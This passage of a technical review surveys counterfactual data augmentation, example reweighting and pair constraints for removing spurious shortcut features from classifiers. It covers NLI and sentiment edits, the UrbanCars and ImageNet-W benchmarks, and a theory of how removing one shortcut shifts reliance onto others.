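| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The linear classifier trained only on original reviews did no better than chance on edited ones. It relied on words such as "romantic" and "horror", which the editors had left in place. These words lost their predictive value when the training set contained both versions.

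The edited test reviews came from the same workers as the edited training reviews, so they favour models trained on edits. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, which suggests that the edits have a recognisable style. Text from other sources is a fairer test. BERT trained on a mix of original and edited reviews was more accurate there than BERT trained on the same number of original reviews. Its accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five kinds of model and these three sources, edits helped in 14 of 15 comparisons.

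Kaushik and colleagues also collected edits for SNLI, where each example pairs one sentence (the premise) with another (the hypothesis). For each of 1,666 training pairs, workers changed the premise twice and the hypothesis twice, once for each of the other two labels. BERT trained on all 8,300 pairs scored 64.6% on test pairs with edited premises, compared with 44.6% for BERT trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. On ordinary test pairs, it scored lower, 73.5% compared with 77.8%.

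Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether these edits help on sentence pairs from other sources. They trained RoBERTa on the same 8,300 pairs and tested it on MultiNLI, which draws on ten kinds of text. The model did better than one trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Minimal edits repeat most of the original wording, so the augmented set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

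On one test, the model trained with edits did worse than the model trained only on the 1,700 originals. The test attaches the phrase "and false is not true" to hypotheses, which doesn't change the correct label but misleads a model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction.

### Edits that miss some core features

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains these mixed results with a linear model. The label is 1 or −1. Each core feature and each shortcut is a number drawn from a bell curve whose mean is positive for one label and negative for the other. An edit flips the label and moves some core features to values typical of the new label, leaving everything else unchanged.

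In the combined data, any feature that the edits don't change occurs equally often with both labels, so least-squares regression gives it a coefficient of zero. If the edits change every core feature, this removes only the shortcut. Otherwise, it also removes the core features that the edits left unchanged, because nothing in the combined data distinguishes them from shortcuts.

For example, suppose a premise describes two children eating pizza. An editor can produce a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis, or by changing "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the model learns to rely on verbs and may fail to detect a wrong number.

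Incomplete edits can therefore be worse than none. Suppose the core features and the shortcut are equally informative in training, and let $a$ be the share of the core features' strength that the edits cover. Joshi and He measure error as the mean squared difference from the output of an ideal model, on test data where the shortcut is random. They state that incomplete edits increase this error when $a$ is below about 0.767. However, their definitions give an error of 1/6 without edits and

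$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

with them, which puts the threshold at one half.

Kaushik and colleagues' data suggest that individual edits are far from complete. When two workers edited the same review, only 25.5% of the positions changed by either worker were changed by both.

To test the prediction on real text, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. These are the average accuracies over five seeds, by type of edit in the test set:

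| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Quantifier changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with a word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

Training on one type of edit improved results on test pairs of the same type and worsened them on the others. This pattern was weaker for replacing whole phrases, a broad category that overlaps with the rest. It was also weaker on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, where training on word replacements raised accuracy on changed quantifiers from 61.0% to 70.8%.

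With the number of training pairs fixed at 1,400, accuracy on MultiNLI rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit. With all types included, training on edited pairs gave higher accuracy than training on ordinary pairs only below about 2,000 examples. Above that, adding ordinary pairs seems to have introduced new core features faster than adding edited ones. Better pretraining also reduced the benefit. On MultiNLI, edits made little difference to BERT's accuracy (60.2% compared with 59.7%) and lowered that of RoBERTa, which is better pretrained, from 73.8% to 70.0%.

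The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut. Contradiction was already the most common label among hypotheses containing a negation word, and adding the edits increased its share. On MultiNLI pairs that contain negation but are not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. Since the workers received no instructions about negation, their edits could reduce the model's reliance on some shortcuts while increasing its reliance on this one.

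### Edits written by language models

Language models can make edits cheaper and more varied. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used them to generate looser rewrites, which change more of the text and in some settings were better training data than human edits.

The edits can also target a known shortcut. In SNLI, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" has the label "contradiction". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* keeps such hypotheses fixed and has a language model rewrite the premise to change the label, so that each phrase appears with conflicting labels. The method keeps an edit only if every language model on a panel of judges approves it. After training on 14,631 edits, their originals and an equal number of ordinary pairs, a small model classified both members of a counterfactual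 pair correctly 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs was 88.4%, about a percentage point lower than with standard training. The test pairs came from the same procedure and targeted the same kinds of phrase, so the result does not measure the effect on other shortcuts.

Checking the edits seems to improve accuracy. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares ways to edit reviews that express separate opinions about different aspects, such as food and service. Accuracy on counterfactual pairs was 62.8% without edits, 64.1% with edits based on word lists, 68.7% with unchecked edits from a language model and 74.6% with validated edits.

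Unchecked edits often fail on harder tasks. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters edit texts to change a BERT classifier's prediction. In English, 87% to 92% of the edits succeeded when the task was to identify a text's topic, but only 43% to 51% when it was to judge sentence pairs. Some of these failures may be the classifier's own mistakes. The researchers still conclude that imperfect edits limited the gains from augmentation.

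Most of this evidence comes from small classifiers. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that fine-tuning large language models with counterfactual augmentation has received limited attention.

### How much data weighting and augmentation need

*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) compares weighting and augmentation as ways to remove a known shortcut. In the main example, the label $y$ is a patient's condition and the attribute $c$ is the caregiver who wrote the clinical note. Some caregivers mostly see patients with certain conditions, so their writing style predicts the diagnosis. The aim is a classifier that works well when style and condition are unrelated.

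Weighting can imitate such data by giving each note the importance weight

$$w = \frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y,c)}$$

Augmentation rewrites each note in the style of every caregiver and keeps the label. With unlimited data and perfect rewrites, augmentation and reweighting minimise the same risk.

With limited data, the rare combinations of condition and caregiver make weighting less precise. Let $D$ be the average squared weight. For a classifier chosen in advance and $N$ notes, the bound on the true risk under weighting exceeds the weighted training loss by

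$$\sqrt{\frac{2D\ln(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{w_{\max}\ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight. For augmentation, the excess over the average loss on the augmented data is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}} + \Delta + \lambda$$

where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the distributions of rewritten and real notes. The term $\lambda$ is the extra risk of the classifier that is best on the rewritten notes, and it disappears when the rewrites are perfect.

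Feder and colleagues' printed formula for $D$ mistakenly swaps the two distributions. As printed, $D$ could never exceed 2 with two labels and two caregivers. The standard bound uses the average squared weight, which has no upper limit. This average equals the number of examples divided by the effective sample size, so in the earlier example $D$ rises from 5.3 when the shortcut agrees with the label in 950 of 1,000 cases to 250 when it agrees in 999. Weighting therefore needs much more data as the correlation gets stronger, while the corresponding term for augmentation does not change.

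However, $\Delta$ does not shrink as the dataset grows. With the shortcut at 95%, $N = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the excess is 0.21 for weighting and $0.05 + \Delta + \lambda$ for augmentation. Augmentation therefore has the better bound if $\Delta + \lambda$ is less than about 0.15. With 100,000 examples, this threshold falls to about 0.013. These are upper bounds, so they suggest which method will do better in a given case but do not prove it.

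Feder and colleagues tested poor rewrites on synthetic data in which the attribute had eight values, deliberately moving each example only part of the way from one value to another. Accuracy fell, especially when the correlation was strong, but even then, training on rewrites that went about a fifth of the way beat the other methods. These errors were mild, because the rewrites kept a correct label and didn't change the core features.

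Real rewrites can do worse. Suppose one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A language model that imitates this caregiver's notes may add false blood pressure readings to other patients' notes. To avoid this, Feder and colleagues used medications and laboratory results to match each patient with a similar one whose discharge summary was written by the target caregiver. They measured how the similar patient's text changed from progress note to discharge summary, as a difference between vectors, and added that difference to the vector for the first patient's earlier progress note. The method assumes that the records include everything that affects both the choice of caregiver and the text, and that similar patients' notes would have changed in the same way.

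They trained on notes from MIMIC-III, a database of 38,597 adult patients, and tested on notes from other hospitals. When the task was to find mentions of medical conditions, augmentation raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8, averaged over five runs. Weighting and Group DRO also helped, but less. Asking a language model to write more notes without matching patients gave the best results on notes from the original source, but did worse than weighting on notes from other hospitals. The methods ranked similarly when the task was to divide notes into sections.

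Feder and colleagues selected restaurant reviews for training so that mentioning food correlated with the rating at 0.72. After this association changed, accuracy was 64% for ordinary training, 68% for weighting, 75% for augmentation with matched reviews and 62% for augmentation without matching. The benefit therefore came from how they generated the reviews, not simply from having more of them.

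### Constraining predictions on pairs

Noisy Counterfactual Matching (NCM), from Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, uses label-preserving pairs as a constraint. For a linear model with coefficients $\theta$, equal outputs on $x$ and $x'$ mean that

$$\theta \cdot (x - x') = 0$$

Each pair stops the model from relying on the one direction in which the pair's two examples differ. If the shortcuts vary in 20 independent directions, 20 perfect pairs with independent differences are enough to remove them all, however many training examples there are.

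Researchers can make counterfactual pairs without identifying the shortcut. For example, two X-rays of the same patient from different machines form a pair, because whatever differs between the images should not affect the diagnosis. Such pairs supply the information that Lin and colleagues showed is missing from inputs and labels alone.

Real pairs also differ in accidental ways, and with enough of them the constraint would rule out useful features too. NCM therefore finds the $r$ directions that account for most of the differences across all pairs, removes only those from the inputs, and then trains as usual. If the pairs' differences cover all the shortcut directions and the noise is small enough, a linear classifier trained with log loss satisfies

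$$\text{test loss} \le \text{training loss} + \|\theta\|\left(\frac{2\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{g}\,\|\varepsilon\| + \sqrt{\lambda_{s+1}}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise in the pairs, and $g$ measures how clearly the removed directions stand out from the rest. $\lambda_1$ is the size of the largest shift in the shortcuts between training and test, and $s$ is the smaller of $r$ and the number of shortcut directions. The last term is the largest shift that NCM fails to remove. This term is large if $r$ is too small, but if $r$ is too large, NCM also removes core features and the training loss rises. For ERM, which removes nothing, the extra term is $\|\theta\|\sqrt{\lambda_1}$, so the guarantee weakens as the shortcut shifts further.

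The bound assumes a linear relation and a test distribution that differs from training only in features that do not cause the label, directly or indirectly. It does not cover shortcuts that are constant across every pair but change at test time.

Bai and colleagues applied NCM to features from CLIP, a pretrained image model, and trained only a linear classifier on top. On Colored MNIST, where colour reverses its relation to the label at test time, they changed the colours to create pairs. The Waterbirds experiment used 240 pairs. These are the results:

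| Method | Colored MNIST, test accuracy | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.3% | 78.1% |
| Group DRO | 12.7% | 68.4% |
| LISA | 69.3% | 72.2% |
| MatchDG, counterfactual pairs | 18.1% | 53.6% |
| NCM, counterfactual pairs | 69.3% | 81.2% |
| NCM, nearest-neighbour pairs | 64.9% | 52.1% |
| NCM, random pairs | 17.6% | 26.9% |

MatchDG penalises differences between paired examples instead of removing directions from the inputs. It did much worse than NCM with the same kind of pairs, so the way a method uses the pairs matters as well as their quality. On Colored MNIST, NCM came close to the 73.0% accuracy of a classifier trained on the test distribution, but accuracy where the shortcut still worked fell from 85.2% to 74.0%.

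On Waterbirds, NCM beat ERM by only three points, and it did far worse than ERM when the pairs were poor. A nearest neighbour from another group may show a different bird as well as a different background, so the constraint can remove features of the birds.

### Augmentation without edits

*Implicit Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Robust Learning* (Zhou, Wu and Ng, 2023) shifts each example's hidden representation instead of editing the example. The shifts go in random directions, including towards other classes, and the label stays the same. A formula approximates the average loss over infinitely many shifts, so the network doesn't have to process them individually, and training takes only 5% to 7% longer.

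For two classes, the approximate loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m+\phi})$, where $m$ is the score in favour of the correct label and $\phi$ depends on the example. When $m$ is large, $\phi$ acts like a weight of $e^{\phi}$ on the example's loss. The effect of ordinary weights fades as scores grow, but the effect of $\phi$ can last because part of it grows with the square of the last layer's coefficients.

The method's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 90.7%, compared with 87.2% for Group DRO and 83.3% for giving rare groups more weight. On Waterbirds it was 90.7%, almost the same as Group DRO's 90.6%. But the shifts come from the averages and spread of each class in the training data, which reflect shortcuts as well as core features. The method therefore adds no new information about which features are shortcuts, and Lin and colleagues' result applies to it as it does to paired CRM.

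### What each method needs and what a bad edit costs

| Method | Information needed | Effect of a faulty edit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from edited pairs | A label-preserving edit | One correctly labelled example counts too much or too little |
| Training on label-changing edits | An edit of every important core feature, with its new label | The model learns from a wrong label |
| Training on label-preserving edits | A known shortcut, and a rewrite that changes nothing else | The label may no longer fit the text |
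| Pair constraint | Pairs that differ only in shortcuts, with no labels | The model may have to ignore a core feature in every example |

Paired CRM uses none of this information, which is why its weights cannot identify a shortcut.

A faulty edit does limited damage when it is used only to set a weight. In DynaCF, it can at most change the weight of one preference pair from 1 to 0.1 or the reverse, and the judge's original preference stays the same. This may be one reason Liu and colleagues got lower scores when they also trained on the edited responses.

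Suppose a fifth of the label-changing edits used for augmentation fail to reverse the opinion, but the trainer reverses the label anyway. In a balanced dataset, one in ten reviews with positive wording then has a negative label. Even if every original label was correct, the best prediction from positive wording is now a 90% probability of a positive label, instead of certainty. Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because the model can learn the pattern as a new shortcut.

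A single mistaken pair can do the most damage when it is used as a constraint. Suppose (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) are wrongly treated as a label-preserving pair, although their evaluative words are opposite. The model must then give those words a coefficient of zero, and the only coefficients that fit the two positive reviews exactly are (0, 1, 2), which rely entirely on the name and the incidental phrase. NCM reduces this risk when the mistake is small compared with the other differences, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the pairs share.

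## Experiments with several shortcuts at once

Most of the tests described so far involve one known shortcut, so they cannot show whether a model that stops relying on it falls back on another. Testing for this requires data with at least two shortcuts that vary separately. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced two such benchmarks and the first systematic comparison of methods on realistic images with several shortcuts. Many of the methods tested reduced the harm from one shortcut but increased the harm from another.

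### UrbanCars and ImageNet-W

Each UrbanCars image shows a car in front of a scene, with another object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The background is either urban (an alley or a crosswalk) or rural (a forest road or a field road). The object is also either urban (a fire hydrant or a stop sign) or rural (a cow or a horse). Li and colleagues pasted the images together from separate collections, which let them control both shortcuts, the background and the object, exactly.

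In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of images, only the object matches in 4.75%, only the background matches in 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. With 4,000 training images per class, that leaves ten images per class in which neither shortcut works. In the test set, all the combinations are equally common.

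Worst-group accuracy would mostly reflect the images in which both shortcuts mislead, so Li and colleagues defined three gaps relative to in-distribution accuracy, which is the average of the group accuracies weighted by each group's share of the training data. The background gap is the accuracy on images where only the background misleads, minus in-distribution accuracy. The object gap is the same difference for images where only the object misleads, and the combined gap is the difference for images where both do. A gap of −15 means that accuracy on those images is 15 points lower than in-distribution accuracy.

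ImageNet-W tests a shortcut that occurs naturally in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of ImageNet's training images of cartons carry a Chinese watermark with the name of a carton factory or a contact person. Li and colleagues overlaid a similar watermark on every validation image. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across all the models they tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. Even CLIP, which learns from at least hundreds of millions of web images, was 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons with the watermark. One of the datasets used to train CLIP also contains watermarked cartons.

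### One gap narrows and another widens

These are results on UrbanCars, in percentage points. The second column lists the shortcut labels that each method used in training:

| Method | Shortcut labels | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Learning from Failure | None | 97.2 | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 |
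| JTT, errors after 1 epoch | None | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, errors after 2 epochs | None | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL, errors after 1 epoch | None | 95.5 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, errors after 2 epochs | None | 95.5 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
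| Equal groups, by discarding | Background | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Equal groups, by discarding | Object | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |

Group DRO with background labels cut the background gap to about 4 points but more than doubled the object gap. With object labels, it narrowed the object gap and widened the background gap. Discarding images until the labelled groups were equal in size had the same effects, but stronger. This left only about 800 of the 8,000 training images, so some of the widening may come from the loss of data. Group DRO narrowed all three gaps only when it had labels for both shortcuts, and its in-distribution accuracy then fell by 6 points.

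For methods that don't use shortcut labels, the result depended on when they collected the model's errors. After one epoch, ERM's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. Most errors at that point were on images with a misleading background, so JTT and EIIL corrected for the background. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Li and colleagues argue that the errors then reveal the object shortcut better, which explains why the object gap narrowed. But if the model follows both cues equally, its errors should reveal both, so this does not fully explain why the background gap widened.

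The combined gap narrowed in every row, even where one of the other gaps widened. A researcher who looked only at the worst group would have counted all these methods as improvements.

The ImageNet results are weaker evidence about weighting, because Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer and the weights changed little. With the watermark, accuracy fell 26.4 points for JTT and 25.4 for ERM. Learning from Failure increased the watermark's benefit on cartons from 30 to 36 points, but the class has only 50 validation images, so the difference is three images. Pretraining on more data had clearer effects, both good and bad. SWAG, pretrained on 3.6 billion images, lost 20 points on artistic renderings of objects, compared with 50 for a standard model of the same design, but it lost 10.4 points on mismatched backgrounds, compared with 5.4 for the standard model.

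Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, does not need shortcuts to be labelled in each image, but it protects only against kinds of shortcut identified in advance. It trains several final layers on top of one shared network, each on images altered in a single way, such as by swapping the background. Another classifier estimates which alteration a test image resembles, and this estimate sets the weight of each final layer's output. On UrbanCars, the gaps shrank to −2.1, −2.7 and −5.9, with in-distribution accuracy of 96.7%. On ImageNet, the method reduced reliance on the watermark, texture and background together. A single final layer trained on all the altered images reduced most of these effects less, which supports the idea that some alterations interfere with each other.

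### Why removing one shortcut can cause errors

Alavi explained this pattern with a simplified model. It has one core feature and several shortcuts, each of which either agrees with the label or is reversed. Once we know the label, whether one feature agrees tells us nothing about the others. If a feature agrees with the label with probability $u$, its salience is

$$s = \ln\frac{u}{1-u}$$

With unlimited data, logistic regression learns to add up the evidence from each feature. For a group in which the core feature is right, the margin in favour of the correct label is

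$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{j\ \text{agrees}} s_j - \sum_{j\ \text{reversed}} s_j$$

The model classifies the group correctly if $M$ is positive. Alavi calls a shortcut covered when every training example is edited to give the shortcut a random value unrelated to the label. Its salience then becomes zero, so it drops out of the sum.

Take a core feature with reliability 0.9, which has a salience of 2.20, and two shortcuts with reliability 0.95, which have a salience of 2.94 each. These are the margins:

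| Group | No edits | First shortcut covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts agree | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Only the first is reversed | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Only the second is reversed | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Both are reversed | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

Covering the first shortcut improves the worst margin from −3.69 to −0.75. But in the group where only the second shortcut is reversed, the margin falls from 2.20 to −0.75 and the prediction becomes wrong. Until it was removed, the first shortcut had cancelled out the second in this group, so the core feature determined the prediction.

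The damage reduces the number of groups the model gets right from three of the four to two. The improvement doesn't show up in accuracy here, because the model still misclassifies the worst group.

In general, if a shortcut agrees with the label in some group, covering it makes the model fail on that group exactly when the group's margin before covering was positive but no larger than the shortcut's salience. The worst margin over all groups always rises, so worst-group accuracy never falls. This matches the UrbanCars results, where the gaps for individual shortcuts widened while the combined gap narrowed.

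When the first shortcut is covered, the model depends more on the second, even though the second's coefficient does not change. The second shortcut still contributes 2.94, but this now exceeds everything else in the sum, so the model's answer always follows this shortcut.

A different version of the theory applies to noiseless data, where the core feature and the uncovered shortcuts always agree with the label and training continues towards the max-margin classifier. A feature's salience is then the square of its size in the input. The same additive rule applies, but covering a shortcut gives the remaining features a larger share of the coefficients. With a core feature of size 1, shortcuts of sizes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a coefficient vector of fixed length 1, covering the largest shortcut raises the coefficient of the second largest from 0.467 to 0.548.

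### From edits to weights

Alavi's theorems are about edits. The extension to weights below is not in that paper, but it follows in a few steps from the same assumptions.

Let $z_1$ record whether the first shortcut agrees with the label, and give each example the weight

$$w(z_1) = \frac{1/2}{P(z_1)}$$

With a reliability of 0.95, this is 0.526 for examples where the shortcut agrees and 10 where it is reversed, the same weights as in the earlier example with 1,000 training examples. They depend only on $z_1$, which is independent of the other features once we know the label. The weighted distribution is therefore

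$$Q(y, z_c, z_1, z_2) = P(y)\,P(z_c)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot P(z_2)$$

where $z_c$ and $z_2$ record whether the core feature and the second shortcut agree. Covering the first shortcut with perfect edits produces exactly this distribution. Since the expected log loss depends only on the distribution, and Alavi proved that it has a single minimum here, both methods lead to the same logistic model. The margins in the middle column of the table apply to weights too, including the new error where only the second shortcut is reversed.

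If reversed examples get $r$ times the weight of the others, the shortcut's salience falls by $\ln r$, so removing this shortcut, which has a salience of 2.94, takes $r = 19$. In two-class tasks, the weights in paired CRM differ by at most a factor of four. Even if exactly the right examples got the larger weights, the salience would only fall to 1.56. The group in which only the second shortcut is reversed would keep a margin of 0.81, so the weights would be too small to cause the new error as well as too small to remove the shortcut.

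In the max-margin case, by contrast, suppose that the core feature and the second shortcut always agree with the label. If the first shortcut also always agrees, the model uses it. If the first shortcut is reversed in even one training example, the max-margin classifier in this simple model gives it a coefficient of zero. Changing the weights makes no difference in either situation, but edits can turn the first situation into the second by adding examples in which the first shortcut is reversed.

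One exception is less likely to make a large network drop a shortcut, because the network can fit the exception using incidental features, as the linear model did in the earlier example with two reviews and an incidental phrase. Group DRO's effects on UrbanCars look more like the logistic case. Li and colleagues stopped training at the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy, so the effect of the weights had not necessarily faded.

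Weighting also requires much more data as the number of shortcuts grows. To make all the groups in UrbanCars equally common, images would need weights of 0.28 where both shortcuts match the label, 5.3 where one misleads and 100 where both do. The effective sample size would be about 290 out of 8,000. With four shortcuts of the same strength, it would be about 10, and the expected number of training images in which all four mislead would be 0.05, so that group would probably be empty and weighting could not correct for it.

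### Networks with two, four and eight shortcuts

Alavi tested the theory on 8,000 training images of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and faint stripes. Each shortcut agreed with the label in 95% of images. Because a program added the shortcuts, Alavi could train networks with every possible combination covered and test each network on all sixteen groups.

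ERM reached 99.2% accuracy on ordinary test images and 0.0% on the worst group. Average worst-group accuracy was 0.1% with one shortcut covered, 0.7% with two, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with all four. A classifier using only the animals could reach about 73% accuracy, so 70.9% is close to the best possible result. Relying on the animals alone also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 26 points.

The theory makes a prediction for each of 512 changes in accuracy, one for every combination of the shortcuts already covered, the shortcut newly covered and the group. Over five seeds, 72.5% of the changes were statistically significant, and 97.6% of those were in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average where the newly covered shortcut agreed with the label and at least one uncovered shortcut was reversed.

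The results contradicted the prediction that, once all the reversed shortcuts in a group are covered, covering another shortcut should not affect accuracy when the core feature is right. Accuracy in these groups fell by 8.5 points on average, mostly when the last shortcut was covered. The network couldn't recognise some of the animals and had been using the remaining shortcuts to classify them correctly.

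Weighting methods did poorly here, even though they used group labels to choose settings. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 0.2%. Group DRO averaged 34.4%, but ranged from 0.8% to 50.1% across seeds. Several groups had no training images, as the calculation above suggests.

In another experiment, Alavi added four more shortcuts and covered only the first four. Accuracy rose from 98.0% to 100.0% when only the covered shortcuts were reversed, and ordinary accuracy stayed above 99%. But accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3% when only the uncovered shortcuts were reversed, a drop that a benchmark limited to the first four shortcuts would not have detected. Of the fifteen groups with only uncovered shortcuts reversed, eleven got significantly worse and none improved.

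The side effect was much smaller on photographs of birds, where the core feature is stronger. Alavi built a version of Waterbirds in which the background agreed with the label in 95% of training images and a watermark in 90%. These are the accuracies over five seeds:

| Shortcuts covered | Only background reversed | Only watermark reversed | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
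| Watermark | 86.2% | not given | 85.8% |
| Background | not given | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Both | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

Covering the background lowered accuracy by 3.8 points where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy by almost 27 points. Most users would accept that trade-off. In the experiment with eight shortcuts, the model's accuracy fell by 42 points in some groups, and its worst-group accuracy remained at zero.

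The gains also depend on editing every example. When Alavi edited only half of the training images of cats and dogs, worst-group accuracy with all four shortcuts covered fell from 70.9% to 40.3%. The covered shortcuts still predicted the label in the unedited half.

### How many faulty edits a model tolerates

An edit is faulty if it changes the core feature but keeps the old label, for example by replacing a landbird with a waterbird and still calling it a landbird. If a share $\delta$ of the edits are faulty, a core feature with reliability $p$ appears to have reliability $p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta$. In Alavi's logistic model, every group stays correct as long as the core's salience remains greater than that of the uncovered shortcuts combined. With a single uncovered shortcut of reliability $\rho$, the tolerance is

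$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \rho}{2p - 1}$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.8$, up to 12.5% of edits can be faulty before the worst group fails. If every shortcut is covered, the limit is 50%. If $\rho$ is 0.95, the worst group fails even with perfect edits.

A model that fits every example exactly is far more vulnerable to faulty edits. If the core feature and the uncovered shortcuts always agree with the label in the original data, they conflict only in a faulty edit, where the uncovered shortcut still matches the label but the core feature does not. To fit that example too, the model has to follow the shortcut. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one faulty edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A single genuine example with the uncovered shortcut reversed would restore some influence to the core feature, and strong enough regularisation also helps.

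The exact thresholds did not carry over to deep networks. On the bird photographs, Alavi had predicted a tolerance of 10% faulty edits with only the background covered and 50% with both shortcuts covered. But with only the background covered, 5% faulty edits reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The formula had left out the shortage of waterbirds, which make up 21% of the images. A corrected version gives tolerances of 3% and 21%, which fit much better, but Alavi derived it after seeing the results. On the images of cats and dogs, accuracy fell gradually with no threshold.

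Faulty edits did more harm when training penalised the model for giving different outputs on an image and its edited copy. With both shortcuts covered and 10% of edits faulty, worst-group accuracy on the birds was 85.9% with this penalty and 96.9% without it. Contrary to expectations, training to an exact fit did better than regularised training when only half of the cat and dog images were edited and 10% of those edits were faulty. Worst-group accuracy was 69.7% with the exact fit and 21.0% with regularisation.

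### When some shortcuts can be left alone

Removing every shortcut is not always necessary. In Alavi's model, all groups are classified correctly once the core feature's salience exceeds the combined salience of the remaining shortcuts. If the second shortcut in the worked example had a reliability of 0.85 instead of 0.95, its salience would be 1.73, and covering only the first would be enough. The bird photographs come close to this case, since covering the background alone raised worst-group accuracy to 93.4%. With the cats and dogs, however, leaving only the tint, one of the two weakest shortcuts, limited worst-group accuracy to 22.1%, because even the tint was more influential than the animals.

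Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, studied a different kind of sufficient subset. They assumed that the dataset records many extra variables, only some of which affect the image. For example, a patient's sex may affect how the retina looks, while a high-sugar diet may cause eye disease without otherwise changing the image. They proved that, with unlimited data, it is enough to make the label independent of the variables that affect the image, using the same importance-weight formula that Feder and colleagues applied to caregivers. Including the other variables makes the weights less stable and doesn't remove any more shortcuts. In a test based on Waterbirds, they recorded twelve variables, of which only the background and a planted camera artefact affected the image. Their statistical tests identified those two in all ten simulations,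 and the model built on them did better on shifted data than one that used all twelve.

The omitted variables were never usable as shortcuts because nothing in the image revealed them, so the result doesn't suggest that a trainer can safely ignore a visible shortcut. The paper also combines weights with a penalty that makes the network's internal features independent of the shortcuts. In a second test, on retinal photographs with one planted artefact, weights alone did not help when the shortcut was reversed. The unweighted model scored 0.69, the weighted model 0.68, and the weighted model with the penalty 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

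Shortcuts can also weaken each other. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on data with background shortcuts, watermark shortcuts or both, then tested them on images with random backgrounds and watermarks. Models trained with backgrounds alone did worst, those trained with watermarks alone did best, and those trained with both fell in between. Adding the weaker shortcut, the watermark, apparently reduced reliance on the background. Zhao and colleagues infer that removing a weak shortcut could make a model rely more on a strong one, although they compared different training sets instead of removing a shortcut from a trained model. In Alavi's logistic model, a shortcut's coefficient does not depend on whether another shortcut is present. The max-margin version fits these results better because removing one feature increases the influence of those that remain.

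A trainer who wants to remove the most harmful shortcut first also has to rank the shortcuts correctly. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures how available each feature is to a network. In one case with two shortcuts, the one that matched the label 95% of the time had more effect on test predictions, but the measure ranked it lower. The measure can miss a shortcut that the network learns later.

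### Measuring removal and shift

A shortcut has been removed if changing it, with everything else held fixed, no longer changes the model's output. A shift can mean either that accuracy falls in groups where a different shortcut is misleading (errors shift) or that the output becomes more sensitive to a different shortcut (reliance shifts). A model can pass the removal test and fail the shift tests because the shift tests examine a different feature. In the worked example, covering the first shortcut removes it completely but still causes errors where the second is reversed.

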